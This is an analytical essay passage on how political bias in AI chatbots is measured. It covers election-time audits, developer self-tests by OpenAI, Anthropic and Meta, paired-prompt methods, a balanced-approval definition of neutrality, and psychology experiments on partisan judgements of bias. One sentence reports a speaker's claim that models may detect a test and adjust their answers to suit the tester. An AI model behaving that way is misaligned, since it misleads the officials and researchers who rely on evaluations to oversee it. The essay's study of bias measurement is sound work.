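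The researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users a week after the election. ChatGPT now picked a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat, according to Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Half of those answers came with memory off, so ChatGPT wasn't simply telling users what they wanted to hear. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for advice had cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit source of official voting information, but none did afterwards. OpenAI may have designed its safeguards to end with the election. Alternatively, a rule about upcoming votes might not have covered the new question, which asked whom participants *should have* voted for.

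On one set of news questions, the judges gave ChatGPT's answers an average of −0.93 before the election and −0.92 after it, which favours the Democratic side. However, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that AI models often classify neutral articles as left-leaning. If Princeton's judges make the same error, these scores overstate the lean. The comparison between answers with memory on and memory off is more reliable because the error would affect both sets and mostly cancel out.

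### Quizzes, languages and combined scores

Many earlier studies gave chatbots political quizzes designed for people. Brookings used such quizzes and acknowledged that they oversimplify political beliefs and can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. Few people ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with 62 statements, as the popular Political Compass quiz does.

The language of the quiz also matters. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. They compared the ten possible pairs of models on the quiz's two scales, which cover left-right position and attitudes to authority. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order in four or five of the ten pairs, depending on the language and the scale. Some of those models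 had scored close together in English, so a small shift was enough to swap them.

Other researchers disagree about how general this is. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors cite a study by Weeber and colleagues, who used statements from voting-advice websites in five European languages and found very few differences between them. A chatbot therefore doesn't necessarily have different politics in every language, but an audit in English can't establish how it behaves in others. Regulators and researchers test mostly in English, so companies have the strongest reason to make their products look balanced in that language.

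Some tests combine several faults in one score. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, and that nearly 36% of them contained a factual error. The 90% figure would be useful to anyone who wants to attack chatbots, but it doesn't show how many answers were biased.

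### Developers that test themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI described its own test for political bias in ChatGPT. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wordings that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model then scored ChatGPT's answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than the models before them. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

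The last figure sounds far better than the Post's 80%, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI divided by all of ChatGPT's answers, including recipes and homework. If one message in a thousand invited a political slant (an invented figure), a bias rate of 0.01% across all messages would mean that ChatGPT failed on one in ten of those messages. OpenAI acknowledged that politically slanted questions are rare. Its estimate may well be accurate, but it doesn't measure how likely a person who asks about abortion is to get a biased answer.

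Anthropic tested its own models and competitors' models for even-handedness between paired prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. The top four scores are too close for their order to mean much, so the fact that Anthropic didn't rank itself first is only weak evidence against rigging. Anthropic also gained from a test that placed it in the leading group while the White House was accusing it of bias. Its best defence is that it published the prompts and grading instructions, so rivals can rerun the test.

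Stray and colleagues criticise the tests used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as proprietary and opaque. This seems too harsh on Anthropic. Their stronger criticism is that none of the companies carefully defines "balance", "bias" or "neutral", and that all three consider only a single American liberal-to-conservative scale.

Independent results help somewhat in deciding which self-reports to believe. Americans in the 2025 study saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, the Post's reporter found GPT-5.5 the most one-sided, and in Stray and colleagues' survey GPT's ordinary answers had the largest gap between liberal and conservative approval. The three teams used different judges and model versions. OpenAI may have reduced the bias in its products, as it claims, but on this evidence it either started with more bias than its competitors or has improved no faster than they have.

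### Meta's admission and its adviser

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta said the conservative complaint was correct. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, it said all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and blamed the text available on the internet. It said Llama 4 refused fewer political questions than its predecessor and gave strongly slanted answers about as rarely as Grok.

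Meta's choice of Grok as a standard was revealing, since Grok's owner was then working for the president. Later tests did not support the comparison very well. Llama 4 did far worse than Grok 4 on Anthropic's paired prompts. In a survey by Stray and colleagues, liberals approved of Llama 4's answers noticeably more than conservatives did, while both groups approved of Grok 4.1's about equally. Meta had measured something slightly different. Anthropic also competes with Meta, though Stray and colleagues do not.

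In the same month Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against companies' diversity policies, sued Meta for defamation because its chatbot had falsely told users that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He had reported the error months earlier, but Meta had failed to stop it. They settled in August 2025, and under the settlement Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on reducing ideological and political bias in its AI. In a joint statement, they said that Meta had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias, but they included no measurements.

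Starbuck had a strong complaint, since a false claim that someone joined a riot is a serious harm whatever their politics, and he had tried to get it corrected before he sued. The settlement fits that complaint less well. The chatbot had invented a fact about a person, which calls for better checks on what it says about people, including those Starbuck opposes. Instead, the settlement gave a campaigner influence over what counts as political bias in a product used by people of all political views. He may sincerely want neutral answers, and Meta may have wanted to hear from a critic, but Meta also ended an embarrassing lawsuit and gained an ally on the right. Without published tests from before and after he got involved, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the chatbot became fairer, more accurate or just more conservative.

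### Testers with political aims

People who sell or campaign for a particular kind of chatbot also publish comparisons. Fox News reported that Musk and other X users promoted a test version of Grok 4.20 by posting its "non woke" answers beside those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. These posts are nearly worthless as measurements because the people posting them could pick the questions that made Grok look best.

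The America First Policy Institute, the pro-Trump think tank that defended the Pentagon against Anthropic, also published a study. According to a summary by Political Bytes (2026), it found that Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta AI tended to frame issues from the centre-left. The institute had an obvious interest in that result, but the 2025 study, in which Democrats did some of the judging, reached much the same conclusion, which supports the institute's finding on the general direction of the slant.

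The government also wants to test the models it buys. GSA's draft contract clause of June 2026 would have let it do so with undisclosed benchmarks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The clause GSA issued in September kept a right to test. At a public session on the draft in July, speakers objected that the neutrality requirements had no objective benchmarks, standard measures or clear procedures. Some wanted GSA to rely on published standards instead. At least one speaker also said that models may detect a test and adjust their answers to suit the tester.

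The replication of the Post's test shows how much freedom an official would have in measuring slant. GPT-5.5 looks heavily slanted under a 30-word limit but fairly balanced, with a mild lean, when asked ordinary questions about live controversies. An official could choose either method in good faith, or could choose the one that justified a decision already made about the vendor. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall complained that the administration had not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to remove it without sliding into censorship.

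### One pair of prompts, step by step

Paired prompts look like the most objective kind of test because both sides get the same treatment. This invented item concerns laws that require voters to show photo identification. The tester sends two requests in separate conversations:

1. "Write a short essay arguing that voters should have to show photo ID."
2. "Write a short essay arguing that voters should not have to show photo ID."

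The tester has already made a judgement by choosing this topic. Voter ID is popular with Americans, including many Democrats, so the second essay defends a minority position. A test made up of such topics would put most of the difficult essays on the left, while one about taxing the rich would put most of them on the right.

The tester also chooses the wording. These two sentences differ by a single word, but neither campaign talks like this. Supporters say that ID laws "protect elections", and opponents say that they "suppress votes". Requests that use the campaigners' own phrases are more realistic but no longer match exactly. If the model treats them differently, it may be reacting to the word "suppress" instead of to the politics.

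Suppose the model writes two essays of about 300 words, each with three clear arguments. The essay in favour of voter ID ends by noting that voters very rarely impersonate others at the polls. The essay against it has no such caveat. A tester who checks whether the model helped both sides equally will say it undermined only one side and mark the pair as slanted to the left.

A tester who cares more about accuracy may defend the caveat because it is true. This tester will instead fault the second essay for omitting a finding that is awkward for opponents of ID laws: a large study of American elections found that strict laws had little effect on turnout. The first tester would delete the caveat without asking for this finding to be added, so a developer that trained its model to satisfy that tester would make it more even-handed but less informative.

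Finally, someone has to turn the verdict into a number. If the grader scores a pair 3 out of 5 for equal treatment, the tester can count that as a pass or a fail. When many pairs fall in the middle, a different cut-off can change a model's overall score by a lot. An AI grader makes scoring faster and more consistent, but the tester still has to make all of these choices, because the grader follows instructions that the tester wrote.

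### Neutrality as balanced approval

In May 2026 Stray and colleagues proposed a definition of neutrality that leaves the final judgment to people on opposing sides of an issue rather than to the tester. Under this definition, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if both sides approve of it about equally and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

They state this precisely with two scores, s₁ and s₂, which are an answer's average approval on each side of the issue, from 0 to 1. The first step is to discard every answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The second step is to choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂. They call its position the point of maximum equal approval.

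The first step keeps a chatbot from passing by refusing every political question. Refusals might annoy both sides equally and so produce a gap of zero, but the chatbot would still fail if another answer pleased both sides more.

To test the definition, the researchers took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. They collected ordinary answers from five models and also had GPT-5.4 argue for each side separately and write a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. Participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. These are the average approval scores.

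| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

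Liberals preferred the ordinary answers of every model except Grok, which had almost no gap. But Grok pleased neither side very much, and its answers reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues. The balanced answer reached the frontier on 85% and was the most neutral of the eight on 60%. GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answer even though its ordinary answers had the widest gap, so it could evidently write for both sides when told to.

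On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than its approval of an answer that took that side. The gap reached 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police budgets. The models' lean also varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of their ordinary answers pleased conservatives more. A politician could therefore find a real example of bias against either side by picking the right issue.

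This method is harder for a developer to rig than self-grading, and the researchers have published their data. The main objection is that people may approve of answers that are inaccurate. In 2023, most Republicans and most Democrats told pollsters that US crime had risen over the past year, while FBI figures showed that violent crime had fallen. A chatbot that repeated the popular belief might well have pleased both sides more than one that corrected it.

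Stray and colleagues limit the definition to disputes about values, which avoids the clearest cases. But real questions often mix values with facts, as the voter ID essays do. Stray and colleagues suggest that seeking approval from both sides should encourage accuracy, because each side would punish falsehoods that help the other. That is plausible when the sides disagree about the facts, but seeking shared approval would not protect against a mistake they share or the omission of a truth both find unpleasant.

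The definition could also reward a side for being hard to please. Suppose a chatbot can give any answer between the fully liberal and fully conservative ones in the table, and each side's approval changes linearly between them. The two sides approve equally when the answer is about 52% of the way to the conservative end. If conservative leaders then persuade their supporters to distrust chatbots, and conservative approval of every answer falls by 0.10, the point of equal approval moves to about 70%. The "neutral" answer has become more conservative although nobody's views on policy have changed. Liberals could do the same in the other direction.

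Nobody had a reason to try this in the survey, because nothing depended on the ratings. Parties would have a reason if a government made balanced approval a condition of its contracts. A campaign to convince voters that chatbots are biased would then change what counts as neutral, even if the accusation was false when the campaign began.

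## Experiments and surveys on how people judge bias

Stray and colleagues let people on both sides decide whether an answer is neutral, but those people's judgements may be sincere and still depend on which side they are on. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with news reports, lawsuits and moral dilemmas. In experiments, they can keep the material the same, change who benefits from it and see whether people's judgements change, a test that isn't possible with the records of Musk, Bailey or the White House.

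### One news broadcast, two complaints

In September 1982, shortly after the Israeli army entered West Beirut, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps there. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Sixty-eight students described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed.

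| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each camp thought the news favoured the other. They also disagreed about what the programmes had contained, but even after the researchers adjusted for this, the camps still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. Someone who is sure that nearly all the good arguments are on one side will see a balanced report as distorted, and could easily see a chatbot that gives each side a paragraph the same way.

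In both camps, the students who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their side. The neutral students' ratings were closer overall to those of the pro-Israeli group, but this was true only of the neutral students who knew little about the conflict. The better-informed ones came out about halfway between the camps, so the overall result doesn't establish that the pro-Israeli complaint was fairer. At least one camp was wrong about the direction of the bias, but the experiment can't show which.

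The effect doesn't always appear. In a telephone survey of 160 voters by the same researchers just before the 1980 presidential election, 66% said the media had been fair, although 89% of those who saw a bias thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, but few of those people still felt strongly about either man. Scores of later studies on other subjects have found the effect, so it is well established, but mainly for people who care a lot about the dispute.

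This effect makes it more impressive that Democrats, like Republicans, thought most chatbots leaned left. The effect could still explain why Republicans saw a stronger lean, though Democrats may also have underestimated a lean that suited them.

### Learning one's side before reading the case

The Stanford students already had loyalties, which came with different knowledge and experience, so the study can't show that having a side caused the disagreement. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) dealt with this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by assigning sides at random.

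*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment in which pairs of students received 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. Before negotiating, each student wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the real award, $30,560, earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a figure, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 to them. Delay cost both students money, and if they failed to agree, they had to accept the judge's award and pay further legal fees.

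Half the pairs learned who was the motorcyclist and who was the driver before they read the testimony. The others learned this only after reading everything and recording their two judgements. Both groups negotiated with the same facts and the same money at stake, so they differed only in when they learned their roles. Among pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

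The researchers paid the students for accurate guesses, so the students had no reason to lie. Those who read the file as the motorcyclist honestly expected a more generous judge than those who read it as the driver. This is a nearly pure case of motivated reasoning, and it shows why sincerity is weak evidence of impartiality. Asking the students whether they believed their estimates would have confirmed that they did, but not that the estimates were fair.

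The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers in a laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication a success, which seems generous. They did find evidence for the proposed explanation, because the students gave more weight to arguments for their own side, and this accounted for the whole fall in settlements.

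People can correct this bias by considering the weaknesses in their own case, but not by learning that the bias exists. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students negotiated the same lawsuit, and their results counted towards their grades. The researchers asked half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. There were only 49 pairs, and the failure rates reflect one failure in the first group and nine in the second, so the true benefit could be much smaller. In earlier work, some of the same researchers warned people about self-serving bias, but this made no difference because people expected their opponents to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

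### Principles that change with the case

Self-interest can affect which principle people think is fair, as well as how they read the evidence. *Creating Convergence* describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25, and participants said how much someone who had worked ten hours should get. When they imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker, they said $35.24 on average, which is almost the same hourly rate. When the other person had worked longer, they said $30.29, which is closer to equal pay. The Philadelphia delegates Elster describes chose between principles in much the same way.

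Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether politics has this effect even when people gain nothing personally. They asked 88 California students whether it was right to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save a hundred people. Half the students read about Tyrone Payton, who would die to save members of the New York Philharmonic, and half read about Chip Ellsworth III, who would die to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to assume Tyrone was black and Chip was white. Liberal students were more willing to accept killing Chip than Tyrone. More conservative students treated the two alike.

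A second experiment, with 176 people, used a story about an overloaded lifeboat and changed only the victim's name. Liberals again favoured Tyrone. Of the participants the researchers asked directly, 92% said they would have given the same answers if the victim had been of another race.

Conservatives were also inconsistent when asked about the Iraq war. The researchers asked 144 students about a military attack that would foreseeably kill innocent civilians. Conservatives were more willing to say that a greater good could justify the deaths when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference. This comparison is harder to interpret than the lifeboat one because the attackers changed along with the victims, and someone could accept one side's aims and reject the other's.

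All these samples were small and several results were barely statistically significant, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single number. The least trustworthy result comes from the final experiment, which tried to shift people's principles by having them unscramble sentences with patriotic or multicultural words. That result was borderline, and other researchers have often failed to reproduce experiments of this type.

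Uhlmann and colleagues also gave 38 students both trolley stories, and their two answers correlated almost perfectly (0.98). Liberals who read about Tyrone first rejected the sacrifice and then rejected it for Chip as well, while those who read about Chip first were more accepting of both. Once they could see that consistency was at stake, they stuck to whichever answer they had given first. Someone who complains about a single chatbot answer doesn't face this pressure to be consistent. Showing them the chatbot's answers to a pair of prompts would create it, although the order could still influence their verdict.

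Even descriptions of physical events can depend on who benefits. In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) showed 202 American adults a video of a demonstration. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, participants heard that police accused the protesters of threatening people and blocking a building, while the protesters said they were only making their case with passion. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic, opposing abortion, and half believed they were outside a military recruitment centre, opposing the ban on openly gay soldiers.

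People with opposed cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about what the same protesters had done. People with the same outlook also disagreed with each other when the researchers told them the protesters had different causes. This was a reversal test, and both sides failed it. Because each participant saw only one version, the test can show bias in groups but can't identify which individuals would have judged the protesters differently had the cause been switched.

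### Facts, party advantage or preferences

Democrats and Republicans may disagree about what a technology company should remove for at least three reasons. They may believe different facts, want to protect their own party, or differ on whether companies should remove false material at all. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, designed an experiment to separate these reasons, which they call the fact gap, party promotion and the preference gap. An earlier draft called the preference gap a "value gap".

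In the summer of 2021, 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans from a panel meant to represent the country took part in a survey. Each person saw two political headlines from social media, one that helped their own party by attacking the other and one that did the reverse. One pro-Republican headline claimed that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. Participants then said whether the social media company should remove each headline, whether removing it would be censorship, and whether they would report it as harmful.

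The researchers told everyone that fact-checkers had found both headlines false, which should have put an end to any disagreement about facts. They could then measure party promotion by checking whether people were more lenient towards the falsehood that helped their own side. If Democrats and Republicans still disagreed regardless of which party a headline helped, that difference was the preference gap. These are the shares who wanted the company to remove each kind of headline:

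| False headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helps Republicans | 75% | 34% |
| Helps Democrats | 64% | 34% |

Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to want false headlines removed even when the headlines helped Democrats, so party advantage does not explain everything. Republicans treated headlines that helped either party alike, while Democrats were 11 points less likely to want a headline removed if it helped their own party. Democrats were also 13 points less likely to report such headlines as harmful. Neither party favoured its own side when judging whether removing a false headline was censorship, but 65% of Republicans thought it was, compared with only 29% of Democrats.

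People who were told that the headlines were false still rated about 20% of them as accurate, and did so more often when a headline helped their own party. Democrats accepted 25% of the headlines that helped Democrats and 11% of the others, while Republicans accepted 32% of the headlines that helped Republicans and 21% of the others. Some of what looked like party promotion could therefore have been honest error.

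The researchers looked first only at people who agreed that a headline was false, and then only at eight headlines that both parties found about equally unbelievable. In both cases Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want the headlines removed, and some party promotion by Democrats remained. The researchers also estimated how much of the Democrats' leniency came from their beliefs about accuracy. Of a total effect of about 10 points on removal, 6 or 7 came from believing the headlines that helped their party, and about 4 were left for party promotion. This estimate assumes that nothing else influenced both what people believed and what they wanted removed, although the researchers found that it would hold under fairly large departures from that assumption.

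Preferences accounted for by far the largest share, 30 to 41 points depending on the headline. Party advantage accounted for about 4 points among Democrats and none among Republicans. Factual disagreement accounted for 6 or 7 points, but the researchers had deliberately suppressed it, so this figure understates how much it matters when headlines are not labelled.

### Where a preference comes from

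These results count against the assumption that the other party's principles are only a cover for its interests. Republicans who called removing lies censorship held that view even when the lies were about their own politicians.

A consistent principle can still serve a party. Appel and colleagues cite evidence that misinformation favouring Republicans is more common on social media, so a general rule against removing misinformation would help Republicans more often than Democrats. Voters may also have adopted their view from party leaders who had their own reasons for holding it. A study about fifteen years earlier found that Democrats defended free speech more strongly than Republicans. Deep moral differences between the parties seldom reverse that quickly, which suggests that leaders or circumstances had some influence. A voter can therefore hold a principle sincerely and apply it fairly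 even if a strategist first promoted it for advantage.

Another experiment supports the finding that preferences matter more than facts. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) describes showing 2,564 people invented posts that denied an election result, the Holocaust, climate change or the safety of vaccines, with details such as who had posted them varied. The account holder's political party had little or no effect on whether people would remove a post. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts on all four subjects, even among people with accurate beliefs about the subject. Appel and colleagues report that the parties largely agreed about the facts of the Holocaust but still differed by about 30 points on removing posts that denied it.

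Partisanship is more visible when people choose what to judge. Martel (2024) cites evidence that volunteers in community fact-checking systems, who choose which posts to flag, are more likely to flag posts from the other side. Appel and colleagues assigned the headlines, so their participants couldn't skip false ones that favored their own side. Politicians who complain about chatbots, like the volunteers, choose what to judge. Bailey picked a ranking that embarrassed Trump out of everything that chatbots say about presidents. An official might judge each answer fairly and still produce a one-sided record if he saw only answers unfavorable to his side.

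### What the public wants from chatbots

In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, about 60% of Americans distrusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and only 2% trusted it fully. Large majorities of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Neither result shows support for a political neutrality rule. People who want safe products may not want officials to decide what counts as a balanced answer about abortion, and AI that makes decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, raises different worries from AI that discusses politics.

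A survey question about government-enforced neutrality would also be hard to interpret, because people may be judging whoever runs the government. A Republican who supports such a rule under Trump might oppose it under a Democrat. Pollsters could test this by telling half the respondents that a Democratic administration would enforce the rule and the other half that a Republican one would. That would repeat the design of Appel and colleagues on a subject where the parties' leaders have partly reversed positions. In 2021 Republicans objected to political pressure on technology companies, but by 2025 a Republican White House was setting conditions on chatbots' answers, and Markey, a Democrat, was urging companies to resist.

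In Stray and colleagues' survey of how people react when a chatbot takes sides, each side liked the balanced answer nearly as much as one that argued its own case, and far more than one that argued against it. People with nothing at stake seem to dislike a chatbot that opposes them much more than they want one that agrees with them. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to build a neutral chatbot, although people can approve of an answer without judging it fair.

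Jillian Fisher, lead author of the paper that called political neutrality in AI impossible, also ran an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or unaltered chatbot. They then gave opinions on obscure policy questions and divided a city's budget. Participants from both parties moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own politics. As in Vallone and colleagues' failed studies after the 1980 election, most participants probably had no strong feelings about the questions, so they had little reason to suspect hostility. If so, public complaints are a poor guide to where slant does most harm, because people complain about famous disputes on which they have made up their minds and may not notice a slant on subjects where it could change their opinions.

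### From students to officials

Most of the people in these experiments were students or ordinary citizens, and none was a president, a regulator or the owner of a rival chatbot. The closest evidence about professionals comes from lawyers and negotiators. Spamann (2024) reviews research in which practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases were biased towards their side. But lawyers often choose whom to represent, so some may have joined a side because they already thought it was stronger. This problem is worse with politicians, who usually join a party because they agree with it.

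Random assignment removes that problem, but researchers can rarely use it on people with real power. To study why some people are more prone to these biases than others, Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent one side of an injury claim. The experiments measure average effects, so even a large one wouldn't show that Trump, Musk or any particular official at China's internet regulator had reasoned this way.

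Professional life could weaken or strengthen the bias. Officials have lawyers and opponents who point out weaknesses in their case, roughly as the business students had to do for themselves. But officials also have much more at stake than a dollar or a grade, and they often surround themselves with allies. They also tend to be well informed and committed, like the people who saw the most hostility in the Beirut coverage. *Creating Convergence* expresses doubt that experience corrects the bias. A negotiator who keeps losing in court can blame unfair judges, just as a politician who keeps getting unwelcome answers can blame the chatbot.

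The exercise that worked on the business students would be easy to adapt. Before filing a complaint about a chatbot, a party could list the answers in which that chatbot favours the party's side. But the students made their lists in private, and a politician who published one would give opponents evidence to use against him.
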